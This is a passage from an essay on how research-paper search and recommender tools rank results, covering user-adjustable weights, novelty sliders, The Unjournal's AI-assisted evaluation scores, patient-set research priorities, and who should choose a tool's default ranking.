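Some tools already let users change how results are ranked. *pathfinder* (2024), a search tool for astronomy, lets users switch on extra weight for citations, dates or keywords. Its developers argue that citations help with a question such as which theory is prevalent, while dates matter more for finding the most distant galaxy known so far. *Paper Circle* (2026) publishes the weights for its three modes and lets users override them. Its discovery mode gives novelty a weight of 0.4 and similarity 0.3, and its stable mode gives them 0.1 and 0.5. *Paper Circle* describes stable mode as prioritising "relevance and authority",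 but users can see from the published formula that it contains only similarity, recency, novelty and keyword match, none of which measures authority.

A control has less effect if it acts late in the process. When a Keenious user sorts by citations, the tool only reorders the papers it has already found (at most 1,000 by default).

Dunivin and Smaldino expect that most people will not use detailed controls. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) list designing controls that people will use as an open problem. Their review, which mainly covers recommenders for social media, news and entertainment, reports that users can be more satisfied when given controls that do nothing, and may not notice even large effects from controls that work. An operator should therefore measure how a control changes what people see, not just ask whether they like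 it.

A language model could make ranking controls easier to use by turning a request for "less popular" papers into a lower weight on popularity. This is safer if the user can inspect the weight. If the model instead ranks the papers itself, the user cannot tell how closely the ranking follows the request.

Personal rankings may also narrow what people read. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) cites a study in which collaborative filtering reduced the variety of content over time. The usual tests can miss this narrowing. For example, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Sci-Surf* that written profiles of users' interests improved a paper recommender's predictions of their preferences by an average of 10.4% over a month. A recommender could do well on that test by showing people more of what they already like, and models of personal taste carry the same risk. Weights that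 readers set for themselves seem less dangerous than profiles that a system infers, because readers can see the weights and change them back.

### Finding unfamiliar work

The survey *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025) concludes that recent work has focused on accuracy and personalisation and has neglected tools that deliberately show people unexpected but valuable papers.

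One exception is Bridger, which Portenoy, Radensky and colleagues (2021) describe in *Bursting Scientific Filter Bubbles*. It recommends authors as well as their papers. Software extracts the tasks, methods and resources, such as datasets, that each author's papers mention. One version finds the authors whose tasks are most similar to the user's, perhaps 1,000 of them, then ranks those with the most different methods first.

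Twenty computer scientists each judged 12 authors whose names were hidden. Four came from this version of Bridger, four from a version that matched only tasks, and four from SPECTER, which matches authors by overall similarity. Participants ticked the papers, topics, tasks, methods and resources that were interesting and not too close to their own work. More of them preferred Bridger's suggestions overall, but SPECTER did slightly better when the team counted only the papers. Interviews suggest this is partly because people can tell at once whether a task is new to them, while almost any unread paper on a familiar topic looks slightly new.

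Bridger suggested authors whose citations, publication venues and co-authors overlapped less with the participants' own, which is good evidence that the tool reached other research communities. Some participants did not want to explore those communities. One language researcher passed over a suggestion because it was not really a language-processing paper, and another had no intention of starting on neuroscience. The study measured interest on the day, so it does not show whether the suggestions led to any research. Bridger also gave more weight to an author's highly cited papers, so popularity still had some influence.

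ResearchHub offers a slider for novelty, α, and scores papers by

(1 − α) × relevance + α × novelty,

where novelty is the distance from the closest paper the user has bookmarked. In a simulation with 500 papers, setting α to 0.2 raised novelty by 14%, and the tool still found the target paper in the top ten 75.4% of the time. At 0.4, novelty rose by 31%, but the tool found the target only 31.8% of the time. The developers recommend values between 0.2 and 0.4, a range over which the loss grows quickly. The simulation may exaggerate this loss, because each target was itself close to the papers the imaginary user knew. The developers have not yet tested the tool with researchers doing real work.

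### Stating what a score is for

The Unjournal commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research that could inform important global decisions. Its 2026 dashboard, *Research candidates for evaluation*, uses AI models to help choose which papers to evaluate. A score from 0 to 100 estimates the value of commissioning an evaluation, not the quality of the research, so a prominent but flawed paper can score higher than a rigorous but obscure one.

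Users can switch to a second set of weights meant for people looking for useful research. The table gives both sets, with invented scores out of ten for two papers.

| Criterion | Weight for readers | Weight for evaluation | Paper P | Paper Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to decisions | 40% | 30% | 8 | 7 |
| Methods | 25% | 10% | 4 | 8 |
| Real-world influence | 20% | 10% | 8 | 4 |
| Prominence | 15% | 0% | 9 | 2 |
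| Timing | 0% | 20% | 5 | 7 |
| Neglect, or value of evaluation | 0% | 30% | 3 | 8 |

With the weights for readers, P scores 71.5 out of 100 and Q scores 59. With the weights for evaluation, P scores 55 and Q scores 71. Someone who saw only one of these totals, without knowing its purpose, could easily misunderstand it.

The dashboard also has a view that hides existing scores and analyses until the user has rated a paper, and lists papers from newest to oldest. This is meant to reduce *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. The view is optional, so people who use the full dashboard may still give ratings that lean towards the AI's.

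The Unjournal combines human and AI ratings using weights it calls "admittedly ad hoc". It gives the AI's score a weight of 3 and a quick human vote a weight of 1. If the AI gives a paper 80 and one person votes "Strong No", which counts as 10, the combined score is 62.5. If that person instead submits a full rating of 10 with 20 words of discussion, the weight of their rating rises to 3 and the combined score falls to 45. The Unjournal does not verify public raters' identities, so an author's rival could lower a paper's score this way.

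Published weights are easier to game, but keeping them secret offers only limited protection, since authors can guess that citations and confident abstracts help. The Unjournal tells users to treat small numbers of ratings as indicative, and its team makes the final decisions. When it announced its very early prototype, it said the AI's recommendations were not yet well calibrated and many were mediocre.

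### Asking patients what matters

The Unjournal chose its own criteria, but the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit, helps partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians agree on which questions about a condition matter most. It has supported more than two hundred of these partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* explains that each partnership finds its own funding, which cannot be commercial.

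Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) describe the process in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*. A partnership first surveys people for questions and removes those that systematic reviews have already answered. A public vote, usually over one or two months, cuts the list to 30 or fewer. At a final workshop, small groups with changing members rank the questions in up to three rounds, and all the participants then agree on a top ten.

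The results differ sharply from what researchers study. Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in the first 14 partnerships' priorities with those in UK trials registered from 2003 to 2012. These are the figures from their later correction:

| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
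| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, therapy, exercise, services and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The real gap may be somewhat smaller, because the register consists mostly of trials and researchers may study non-drug treatments in other ways. But it is large enough to affect a ranking. A search engine that orders asthma papers by citations would probably favour drugs, because researchers study them more. The asthma partnership gave priority to breathing exercises, which one leading researcher said would never otherwise have received so much support, and a funded trial followed.

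An operator could match papers to these questions and offer "patients' priorities" as a labelled order. This might help neglected fields most. Palliative care, for instance, received 0.23% of UK health research funding in 2022, according to *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care*, although about 90% of people near the end of life are likely to need it. The partnerships rank only questions, so the operator would still have to judge how well each paper answers them. The process is also slow and takes a lot of work, and the patients who volunteer may not be typical.

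### Who should choose the default

Most people will probably keep a tool's default order, so even when users can change the ranking, the operator mostly decides what it favours. Users should still have controls, because only they know the purpose of a search, but controls that few people use do little to change which papers a whole field reads.

Scientific communities know their subjects and could set different defaults for astronomy and medicine. But their established members might choose weights that favour their own work, and supporters of a dissenting view would usually be outvoted. In 2015, a group of paediatric emergency researchers in the UK and Ireland published a list of research priorities based only on the views of its own members. Their successors acknowledge that the list left out patients and families, and that the members may have had their own research agendas. Researchers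 have since addressed most of the questions on the list, so a community's priorities can influence what gets studied.

Funders and the public have a strong claim to a say in what a ranking favours when they pay for the research and live with its results, as in medicine. Their claim is weaker in number theory, where few outsiders could judge which results deserve attention. Stray and colleagues argue that everyone a recommender affects has a stake in its design, including people who never use it. For example, a patient may be affected by the search engine their doctor relies on, but user settings give the patient no say in how it ranks research.

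Competition between tools would let dissatisfied readers switch, but they can choose well only if they can see how the tools differ. Dunivin and Smaldino suggest that operators may favour highly cited papers because safe results bring fewer complaints, and competition could strengthen that incentive. Tools built on different companies' language models may also offer less choice than they appear to, because those models share most of their preferences about which papers to cite.

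The best default probably depends on the query. For a narrow question, the tool should rank by relevance and give citations no weight. For a broad one, the operator could offer a few named orders for breaking ties, such as "most cited", "newest" and "patients' priorities", and say who chose the one that appears first.
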